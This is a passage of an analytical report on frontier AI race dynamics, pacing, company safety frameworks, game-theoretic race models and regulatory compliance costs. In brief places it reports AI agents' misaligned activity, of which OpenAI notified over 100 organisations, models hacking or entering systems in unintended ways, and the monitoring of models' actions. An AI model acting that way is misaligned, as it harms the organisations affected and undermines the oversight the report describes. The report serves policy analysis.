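- **Internal controls** monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team** checks that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
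- **An independent external auditor or evaluator** assesses whether the controls are working.
- **An independent committee of the board** oversees all this, receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they reveal.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord leaves room for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

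A company could satisfy all four layers and still develop AI as fast as its chips allow. The duty to fix problems might delay a model if an auditor found something serious, but the company's own board committee would judge whether the fix was good enough. Amodei writes that the Accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. But an outside auditor who checks whether controls work may see much less than an evaluator with an employee's access, and so may be less able to reassure a rival about what the company is building.

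The Accord also has little enforcement and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding," and Rugaber and colleagues report that he suggested a committee of about 10 people would oversee it. At the same event, Amodei said the mechanism for addressing the risks was still under discussion. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the arrangement needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

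The Accord was probably easy to sign because it hardly affects who is ahead. Every signatory that trains frontier models takes on the same duties, so none of them falls behind another by signing. Signing is therefore weak evidence of what any of them would do if safety required falling behind.

### The argument that the United States can afford to slow down

Pacing means running frontier AI research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the computing power that labs spend on it, while continuing to deploy AI. Parrack assumes the safety case for pacing and argues that the United States can do it without losing its advantage over China. The usual objection is that China would catch up, but Parrack argues that the real American advantage is a multiyear lead in computing power, and that a research lead of a few months matters much less.

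Suppose a Chinese lab put all its computing power into research. An American lab with 3.5 times as much could match its speed, at equal capability, with 29 percent of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers. If it put twice as much computing power into research as the Chinese lab, it would pull further ahead and still have 43 percent of its chips left over. It could also stop research for three months and then, at 1.9 times the Chinese lab's speed, regain the lost lead in a little over three months.

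Parrack adds that computing power is useful even if it does not speed up research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including systems that defend against attacks. If China put half its chips into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much computing power left for deployment as China. That figure assumes that American companies together use only as much computing power for research as China does. If four companies each matched China's amount separately, the ratio would be 14.

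Pacing might also slow a developer less than it appears to. Parrack compares it to a runner keeping a steady pace over a long race, and cites the weeks or months that OpenAI lost to its setbacks. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. Careful work could have avoided some of this. But if a six-week delay to pretraining really sets progress back only a few days, an unplanned interruption of similar length may not set it back much more, provided research continues. Avoiding setbacks could therefore save less time than the comparison suggests.

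Security may be the strongest part of the case. If China can steal or copy American models, a research lead is worth little, no matter how fast the United States develops them. Time spent securing the labs helps protect the lead that remains.

### How the computing argument could fail

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. In the first, China pools its computing power and the United States can't. American companies compete with each other, so no single lab controls all the American chips counted in the nine-to-one ratio. If the leading Chinese lab has a quarter of China's computing power, pooling would give it four times as much, slightly more than the leading American lab has, eliminating the American advantage in research speed. The United States would still have far more chips overall, but it would need a way to combine its companies' efforts.

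The second danger is that export controls fail while the United States is going slowly. This matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. If the ratio of computing power halved every year, it would fall from nine to one to a little over two to one in two years. The many years of slowdown Lifland considers necessary could outlast the advantage that is supposed to make them possible. Amodei wants to strengthen the controls for this reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the three bills Amodei backs to restrain China, one of which concerns chip security.

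The United States might also lose its lead by accident. It would have to decide how fast to go based on what it knew about Chinese models, and it knows even less about unreleased Chinese models than American companies know about each other's. With a lead of only a few months, underestimating China's progress by a few months would be enough to put China ahead. Greater computing power would help the United States recover, unless the first country to automate AI research gained an advantage that more chips couldn't overcome.

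Even so, the argument probably justifies a moderate slowdown. Mowshowitz agrees that the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland does not dispute that the United States has some room to slow down, but he wants to use it differently. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer of an international slowdown is serious, and then try hard to negotiate one. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

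Parrack's argument is much weaker for a company acting alone. A lab that slows down by itself faces American rivals with similar computing power, so it can't count on a 1.9-fold speed advantage to regain its position. The nine-to-one ratio is a reason for American companies to slow down together under a common rule.

### Does a slowdown protect the companies already in front?

Critics suspect that leading companies want a slowdown because it would preserve their lead. Chen (2026) argues in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* that Amodei's call, and his rivals' support for it, let the largest labs present themselves as the natural choice to write safety rules. Smaller competitors would then bear compliance costs that the large labs can absorb. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to legislate on AI safety without shielding leading companies from competition.

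The way the rules are being written gives the charge some support. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies met officials at the White House to discuss regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller labs were unhappy that the framework was not public. The Accord then gave its signatories the job of setting standards together. It binds nobody else today, but if Congress later made those standards law, companies that had no part in drafting them would have to comply.

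A limit on speed would work differently from a duty to hire auditors. The wait that Amodei proposes would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would bind the leader first. A laggard could keep using its weaker model for research and close some of the gap, but it would face the same limit as it reached the frontier, making it harder to overtake the leader. The leader would lose some of its lead but gain protection from being suddenly overtaken. Whether that trade is worthwhile for the leader depends on how likely it thinks it is to be overtaken that way without the limit.

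Support for pacing also extends beyond the incumbents. Schulman and Sutskever signed the July statement, and both are at newer companies that would gain little from locking in the current ranking. Some of the leaders may still hope to benefit from a pacing rule, but a rule can be useful for safety even if they do. It is sensible to judge a rule by whom it burdens and who writes it.

Mowshowitz complains of nearly the opposite, that Anthropic is too attached to being in front. Amodei admits that a company can raise others' standards to some extent from behind, and Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic could pursue the same strategy from second place while putting less pressure on its rivals to race. If he is right, the lead helps Anthropic's business more than its mission, and the company could give up more of it.

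### Do leaders slow down alone or only together?

The record so far is consistent with a leader that will slow down a little on its own, but will slow down a lot only if others do too. Anthropic has delayed a training run, begun a short wait and let in evaluators without waiting for other companies. These are real sacrifices that a company that was only talking would have avoided. But the delays it has accepted alone amount to days or weeks of progress, while it has proposed delays of months through legislation. The employees who signed the July statement asked for tools that would work across the whole frontier, and the Accord does not slow anyone.

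Fudenberg and Koh's model would predict roughly this behaviour at intermediate levels of danger, where two firms both prefer to pace but neither wants to do it alone. A company that liked the reputation for caution and wanted to give up as little as possible for it would also behave this way. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes acts as it does because circumstances leave it no choice. Its motives are hard to infer from small sacrifices, since a company that preferred to pace and one that wanted the reputation would both make them.

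A larger sacrifice would be more informative. Pretraining is due to start in January 2027. If a rival overtook Anthropic before then and Anthropic's security or alignment work was unfinished, the company would have to choose between meeting its own standard and staying competitive.

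## Do laggards that take risks wear down the safety rules of the leaders?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. All three frameworks allow the company to do less if other developers do less. But none of the companies appears to have announced that it dropped a safeguard because of a particular reckless laggard, and some of their rules became stricter in 2026.

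### Matching, hurrying and getting used to it

A leader might cut corners to match a laggard's speed. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this pressure weakens as the lead grows.

A leader might instead hurry because it wants to finish before the laggard causes a disaster and believes that its own rushed system would be safer than the laggard's. Even a company with no interest in the prize could reason this way.

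A leader could also come to see a weaker standard as normal. If its staff watch competitors release models after a week of testing, and nothing visibly goes wrong, a month of testing may start to look excessive. Even a laggard too far behind to win could have this effect. In the AI race experiment with human players, a rival's unsafe choice predicted unsafe play better than falling behind did, but the players could have been either imitating the rival or defending themselves against it.

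### Hurrying to be the safer winner

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains how fear of a rival's carelessness could speed up a race. Two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence. Whoever deploys first pays a cost, *I*, and wins the whole prize, *V*, if the AI is safe, which has probability π. If it is unsafe, the resulting disaster costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

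- **Going first:** π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- **Going second:** −(1 − π)*D*

The expected harm from the disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. The player prefers to go first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

Suppose deployment costs 1, the AI is safe 90 percent of the time and each player loses 10 in a disaster. A player without a rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 2.22. With a rival, it prefers going first to going second at any prize above 1.11. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, where a player deploys even though it expects to lose. At a prize of 1.5, it expects to lose 0.65 by going first and 1 by going second. If each player lost 20 in a disaster instead of 10, the top of the region would rise to 3.33 and the bottom would stay at 1.11, so a worse disaster makes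 the region larger.

So far both players are equally safe. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

*D* × (its own perceived safety − its rival's perceived safety)

If a disaster would mean a loss of 10 and the beliefs are 0.9 and 0.7, the premium is 2. With a prize of 1.5, the premium raises the advantage of going first from 0.35 to 2.35. The developer would go first even if the AI were worth nothing, because it would expect to lose 2 by going first and 3 if its rival did. The people who fear a disaster most can therefore have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Musk, each of whom has presented his own company as a safer or better alternative to a rival.

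The premium depends on what developers believe. If two rivals each believe they are the safer one, both have a premium of 2, although at least one of them is wrong. A developer that trusted its rival more than itself would have a negative premium, and so a reason to let the rival go first.

A developer that hurries to deploy because it is safer than its rival also becomes less safe by hurrying. Tan assumes that the probability of a safe AI rises with the time spent on safety research, τ, according to 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 1 per year, the probability reaches 0.7 after 1.2 years and 0.9 after 2.3 years. A developer that was safer only because it planned to wait longer would lose its whole safety advantage if it deployed at the same time as its rival. The argument for hurrying therefore works only for a developer that makes more progress on safety than its rival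 in the same time.

The cancellation has a weakness too. It depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way. But if a leader's pause leads its rival to pause, or gives both of them time to make their systems safer, waiting reduces the expected harm from a disaster and the two terms no longer cancel. This is why the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down together. Tan accepts that a leader could put safety first if it knew from reliable monitoring that its rival was far from being able to deploy. But near the end of the race, a laggard could learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and deploy an unsafe system in response.

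### A leader that pauses while the laggard races

In the model of Roussel and colleagues, where two states each pause or race, a leader can also respond to a reckless laggard by staying careful. Roussel and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into four cases:

- **Preemption:** both race.
- **Trust:** both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.
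- **Safe Harmony:** both pause.

The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low. The harm from a catastrophe is measured as a multiple of the value of a safe victory.

| Cost of a catastrophe | No lead | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Trust | Subversion |
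| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

The top row shows a laggard wearing down a leader's caution. With a lead of 0.1, the leader would pause if the laggard did, but the laggard races whatever the leader does, so the leader races too. With a lead of 0.3, the laggard still races, but the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway. At these settings, Subversion requires a lead of more than about 0.13.

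A more harmful catastrophe, a smaller advantage for the winner and more uncertainty about the technology all move the race towards a mutual pause. With a lead of 0.3, the laggard joins the pause once the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.9 times the value of victory. That threshold falls to about 2.5 if the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent. It falls to 1.9 if uncertainty doubles, because cutting corners then does less to improve the laggard's chances.

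Tan's developer hurries and Roussel and colleagues' leader waits, largely because they judge their own rushed work differently. In Roussel and colleagues' account, a leader that races is as dangerous as a laggard that races, so a leader that hurries to stop the laggard from causing a catastrophe mostly replaces that risk with the risk of causing one itself. Tan's developer believes that even its hurried system would be safer than its rival's. A company that rushes for this reason should therefore be able to show that its safety work is better than its rival's at the same speed.

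The two papers also draw opposite lessons from recent history. Roussel and colleagues think people increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this makes a pause more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed, and the declaration on AI risk by 28 countries later that year. Tan observes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning about the risks. The expected prize was probably growing over the same period, so we can't tell from this history whether fear slows a race.

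Roussel and colleagues leave out an option that companies routinely use, which is to continue development with more safety work. They expect it would be the best choice in some narrow range of conditions. Most of the rules that AI companies have written concern this option.

### What the frameworks allow

The table quotes the key wording about rivals from five documents: Anthropic's May 2025 policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, and Versions 2.0 (2025) and 3.1 (2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

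| Company and date | What other developers might do | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Offer similar models that have not demonstrably contributed to severe risks | Security levels "may be adjusted if our empirical understanding of the risks changes" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |
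| Anthropic, May 2025 | Pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Offer a similarly capable model with few safeguards | "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Carry on without strong protections while Anthropic pauses | On its advice for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

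OpenAI attached the most conditions to its clause. Before changing its safeguards in response to a rival, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to prove it. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI announced it. OpenAI appears never to have publicly acknowledged such a change, so it has either not used the clause or broken its condition of public acknowledgement.

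OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's still lets it weaken them a lot. If a leader's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a laggard's rate 3, the leader could drop to 4 and still keep the promise. The condition on overall risk offers more protection, but OpenAI itself decides whether a change meets it.

Google DeepMind's current rules come closest to using rivals' practices as the standard. The company can judge its security adequate if its measures "match or exceed the level of security applied to other models" with similar capabilities. If several companies judged themselves this way, none would have a reason to improve first, and each could relax its security if the others did.

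### When a careless rival makes a safeguard pointless

There is a reasonable argument for these clauses. If a rival's unprotected model already helps people build a weapon, blocking the same help in a second model prevents little harm, because an attacker needs only one. Anthropic gave this reason in its 2025 policy, saying that its own models would add only a small risk in such a situation. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government to regulate.

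The argument is much weaker for accidents. If two models each have an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. The second model adds 9 percentage points, almost as much as the 10 it would add if the first did not exist.

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework partly reflects this difference. The company considers other developers' models when it decides whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough. For models that could automate AI research, where misalignment is a central concern, it compares itself with others only on security against theft. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, covers every category of danger that the company tracks, including AI that improves itself.

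Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that the security levels it recommends against model theft would have limited social value unless the whole field adopted them, and its announcement called this a collective-action problem. This argument holds if a thief wants any capable model and can steal one elsewhere, but it is weaker for a leader whose model is better than anything else the thief could steal. A wide lead therefore makes the leader's own security more valuable and gives the leader less excuse to neglect it because laggards are careless.

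### What Anthropic stopped promising

Anthropic is the clearest example of a developer that cited competitors as a reason for loosening its safety rules. Under its 2025 policy, if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic would pause training of equally or more capable models until it had fixed the problem. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the general pledge to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

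Anthropic's current policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the careful ones would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. This resembles the reasoning behind the saviour premium, since Anthropic thinks the world is safer if it is at the frontier.

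But the change is poor evidence that a reckless laggard wore down a leader. Anthropic named no competitor and said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it relaxed its rule in anticipation. A competitor that is "blazing ahead" is fast but not necessarily reckless, and it may be level with Anthropic or ahead of it. Ordinary competition between leaders would explain the executive's words just as well.

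Anthropic had other reasons to want a looser policy. Two weeks before the rewrite, it reported that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. The old policy also relied on safeguards that nobody had yet specified. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* noted in 2025 that Anthropic had not defined its next level of protections. The company now considers fixed lists of controls too rigid. A pledge to stop training could also have become very expensive for a company with fast-growing revenue, even if every rival had been careful.

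Anthropic's earlier changes show that leaders can loosen their safety rules without pressure from laggards. In October 2024, after completing one round of its main evaluations three days late, Anthropic lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In May 2025, it stopped requiring one security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders because, it said, the dangers in question did not depend on such insiders. Anthropic mentioned no competitor in either explanation. OpenAI likewise stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 because, it wrote, the category did not fit its definition of severe harm.

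A company that wants to relax its rules for convenience might prefer to blame competition. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewritten policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. If a leader can withdraw a promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage, rivals also have less reason to rely on the next one, which makes it harder for companies to slow down together.

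### A promise that depends on the lead

Anthropic replaced the general pledge with commitments that depend on its position in the race. These commitments apply to models that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that are doubling the pace of AI progress by contributing to research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If competitors are close but all have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match or exceed those measures, delaying if necessary.

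These commitments do not cover the case in which at least one close competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing then too, but it does not promise to. Race models predict that a leader faces the most pressure in this case, so a binding promise would be most valuable here and also hardest to keep.

The first commitment turns the idea that a lead allows caution into company policy. But it may rarely apply, because leads are short and rivals' best models are hidden. So Anthropic could be well ahead and still lack clear evidence of it.

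Some of Anthropic's safeguards do not depend on what its rivals do. The company has committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of other developers' actions, so a laggard's recklessness would not justify removing them.

### Rules that held

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence against a steady erosion of leaders' safety rules. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI placed a model in its highest category of cybersecurity danger for the first time. Under the 2025 framework, a model in that category needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI accepted these requirements, though it could have disputed the classification or invoked its clause on rivals. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

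OpenAI also added safeguards. It now monitors its models in most uses, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In November, OpenAI let four outside organisations examine its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage.

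OpenAI probably tightened its rules mainly because it had just suffered an accident of its own. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it attributed the new measures to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence of Astra's capabilities. The case therefore shows that a leader can tighten its rules while rivals are close behind, but not how it would respond to a laggard that was catching up by skipping the same safety work. It is weak evidence against Tan's prediction that limited disasters will not slow the race, since it involves one company's temporary pause.

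OpenAI was also rewriting its framework by August, just as the old rules began to constrain the company. A rewrite could strengthen the rules or make them easier to satisfy.

Google DeepMind's 2026 revision added comparisons with other companies' models, but it also introduced a lower set of danger levels that trigger action earlier, and it raised the recommended security against misuse to cover insiders and well-resourced criminals. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement overall, but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. A framework can therefore become stricter on paper while giving the company more freedom to decide when the strict parts apply.

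The law may limit a leading developer's freedom to loosen its safety rules when rivals take risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, rules out deploying a model if its remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework's rules on accepting and reducing risk make no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI still decides what level is acceptable, but it would have to defend that decision to a regulator.

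### What laggards copy and what they keep quiet

Safety rules have also spread from leaders to laggards. METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first that September. Google DeepMind was the third company to publish one, in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with published policies, and most of those developers were behind the three leaders. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

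Amodei hopes a leading company can have this influence, but companies also had other reasons to publish safety policies. Customers and governments were asking for them, and a developer that expected regulation could gain by writing its own rules first. Laggards that copy a leader's framework can also copy its exceptions. If twelve developers each reserve the right to relax their rules when another does, one careless developer could give the other eleven a reason to relax theirs.

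A published policy is also only a promise, and it does not show how long a developer tested a model, what it found or whether a bad result ever delayed a release. System cards, the test reports that developers publish alongside their models, show more, but each developer chooses what to include. Leaders have begun to give outsiders internal access to check their work. Without similar access to laggards, nobody can say with confidence whether they are less careful than leaders, or by how much.

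That uncertainty affects the leaders' own rules. OpenAI may relax a safeguard only if it can rigorously confirm that a rival lacks one, so a laggard that publishes nothing makes it harder for OpenAI to do so. But secrecy weakens Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors, which applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every close competitor is careful. A laggard that does good safety work in private therefore releases Anthropic from the commitment, just as a reckless one would.

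## Do fixed safety costs fall harder on smaller and lagging developers?

Experience with European privacy law suggests that fixed safety costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget, which might lead a laggard to do less safety work than the leader. But the published estimates for testing and legal compliance are tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model. For a developer near the frontier, a low chance of winning and the time safety work takes are probably stronger reasons to skip it.

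Lagging developers are not always small. Google and Meta could afford almost any safety work regardless of how their models ranked, while a start-up might have to employ fewer researchers to pay for the same work.

### Fixed costs, running costs and delay

A fixed safety cost does not grow with a developer's size or output. Security for model weights, legal compliance and a team that evaluates models are all largely fixed costs. Running costs grow with computing power or use. A monitor that checks a model's actions, like OpenAI's, and a filter that blocks dangerous requests both need more computing power as the model does more work. Delay also costs money, because a developer earns nothing from a model that it is still testing.

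The next table is an illustration with invented numbers. Each developer runs a $100 million safety programme, spends 3 percent of its revenue on monitoring and filters, and loses another 2 percent by delaying a model's release one month.

| Cost | Leader with revenue of $10 billion | Laggard with revenue of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed programme | $100 million (1%) | $100 million (20%) |
| Monitoring and filters | $300 million (3%) | $15 million (3%) |
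| One month's delay | $200 million (2%) | $10 million (2%) |
| Total | $600 million (6%) | $125 million (25%) |

The leader pays almost five times as much as the laggard, but the laggard spends about four times as large a share of its revenue. The fixed programme accounts for the whole difference in those shares. Share of revenue can overstate the burden, though, since a start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors could pay for the programme with 2 percent of that money.

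The table may understate how much delay hurts a laggard. Suppose a new model sells well only until a rival releases a better one. If the leader's model has six months before that happens and the laggard's has two, an extra month of testing costs the leader a sixth of those sales and the laggard half of its own.

### How the chance of winning changes the decision

Suppose safety work costs 20 and is worth 100 to the developer that wins the race. A developer with a 60 percent chance of winning expects a benefit of 60, so it pays for the work. A developer with a 10 percent chance expects a benefit of only 10, so it does not. The two would choose differently even if they were equally rich and cared equally about safety. Any developer with less than a 20 percent chance of winning would skip the work.

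Fixed costs and poor odds reinforce each other. If the laggard were small and its safety costs were lower to match, 5 instead of 20, it would pay for the safety work despite its poor odds.

A laggard also has the most reason to skimp on precautions that it must pay for early. If it could wait to do the safety work until it had won, it would expect to pay only 2, a tenth of the full cost, for the same expected benefit of 10. A developer can delay building filters for a public release in this way, but it has to secure its weights early because a thief might take them during the race.

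This arithmetic assumes that the laggard's safety work matters only if it wins. Suppose the work also prevented an accident that would cost the laggard an expected 15 whether it won or lost. The total benefit would then be 25, and the laggard would pay for the work. Harm to outsiders would not affect its choice unless it cared about them or had to compensate them.

### What the EU AI Act might cost

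The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that decide who gets into a school. Developers of these systems need a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for keeping a product within the rules. CEPS, a research institute that worked on the official cost study, estimated that setting one up costs €193,000 to €330,000 and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The highest set-up estimate equals 16.5 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns €2 million, but 0.03 percent for one that earns €1 billion.

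Opponents of the Act have often quoted higher figures. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) responds to a claim that the Act would add 17 percent to all spending on AI. The 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were a tenth of the total, and only if the developer previously met none of the requirements. Critics also quoted a cost of €400,000 for a small business, a figure they probably reached by adding the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Both numbers still appear, including in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026).

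The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that a smaller part of the burden, documentation and providing information, costs about €8,000 for each high-risk system. The Commission proposed lighter duties for about 1,250 companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, partly because a growing company's duties can suddenly increase when it loses its status as a small business. The change would save each company about €2,000. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the EU has since enacted the wider package of amendments.

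Industry groups describe a heavier burden. The German AI Association (2026) called the Act's demands on start-ups and smaller companies disproportionate. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, in The Parliament Magazine, cites an earlier study by the association that estimated operating costs at €300,000 a year, about two thirds of it for certification. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but official forecasts can also be too low. AEI asked language models to act as compliance officers and estimate the work that a Californian rule on risk assessments would require. Claude and Grok produced estimates of 400 to 580 hours for the first year, compared with 120 in the official estimate, though neither figure is based on observing a company do the work.

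Most of these estimates concern ordinary businesses that use AI in sensitive areas. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is more relevant to the race because it covers developers of general-purpose models. It estimates how much a strict draft of the Act would have added to the cost of each model. Training computation is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used.

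| Training computation | Investment in the model | Internal tests | External tests | Documents and quality system | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

The largest model requires 33 times the investment of the smallest, but its compliance cost is less than twice as high. As a share of investment, compliance therefore costs the smallest developer about 19 times as much as the largest, though that share is still only 1.34 percent.

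The real share could be higher for a small company, because The Future Society assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, whatever the size of its model. If the smallest developer spent a quarter of that, compliance's share would be 2.7 percent. The estimate also leaves out delay, security against determined thieves, and any testing that developers already did. The organization used the figures to argue for stricter rules, although it chose cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries. The models are now several years old, and testing has become more demanding since.

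### What happened under European privacy law

Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente studied how exposure to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, affected companies' profits. VoxEU reports that profits at small information technology companies fell twice as much as at the average company, with no significant effect on large technology companies such as Google and Facebook. Tech Monitor reports falls of about 12 percent for small firms and 4.6 percent for large ones. The two accounts are compatible if the estimate for large firms was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

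Paperwork was probably not the only reason GDPR hurt smaller companies more than large ones. VoxEU suggests that large technology companies offset their compliance costs by taking market share from smaller ones. The law made websites liable for their vendors' privacy violations, which gave them a reason to switch to larger vendors. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Unintended Consequences of GDPR* reports that websites dropped smaller vendors, and that market concentration rose by 17 percent within a week of the law taking effect.

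MIT Sloan describes research that found the GDPR raised the average cost of data by 20 percent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the same research put the increase in total production costs at only 0.1 to 0.6 percent, because data is a small part of what most companies spend. It considers the uneven burden across companies the more robust finding. Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, came to a similar conclusion after reviewing 31 studies, which also link the law to fewer start-ups and less innovation.

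MIT Sloan cites surveys that estimated compliance costs at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for larger ones. Much of the cost therefore grew with company size. A company with $50 million in revenue would have spent 3.4 percent of it at the lower figure, while one with $10 billion would have spent 0.7 percent at the higher figure.

These results may overstate how much a safety law would affect AI developers. CNIL (2025), the French data protection authority, warns that most studies cover online advertising and other digital businesses that depend on personal data, where the GDPR had unusually large effects. The GDPR also restricted companies' use of data that earned them money, whereas a law requiring tests for dangerous capabilities would still let a developer sell a model that passed.

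### What it costs to test a frontier model

Testing costs much more than it did a few years ago. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 to run nine AI models through nine benchmarks once. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so reliable results need repeated runs. Running the full set eight times would cost about $320,000.

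That is still less than 1 percent of the cost of training a frontier model, which the article puts at $50–100 million. The project measured general abilities, but a safety evaluation may also need experts in biology or cyberattacks. In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that thorough and timely evaluation would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, and 1 percent for one with $500 million.

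The cost of evaluation is only partly fixed, because a developer can always test more thoroughly. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that AI agents score higher when evaluators let them use more computing power on a task. A developer that can afford only short tests may therefore underestimate what its model can do. The expense may be a greater problem for outsiders such as universities and journalists, who often cannot afford to check developers' results. As a result, the public depends more on what each company reports about itself.

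No published study appears to compare what leading and lagging AI developers spend on safety. The figures for testing and paperwork suggest that these costs alone would rarely stop a serious competitor. Much less information is public about the costs of security, monitoring and delay, which could be far larger.

### When cheaper computing makes developers safer

The model of Jensen and colleagues also offers a way to think about safety costs that grow with capability. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety:

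performance = *B* × (computing power for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

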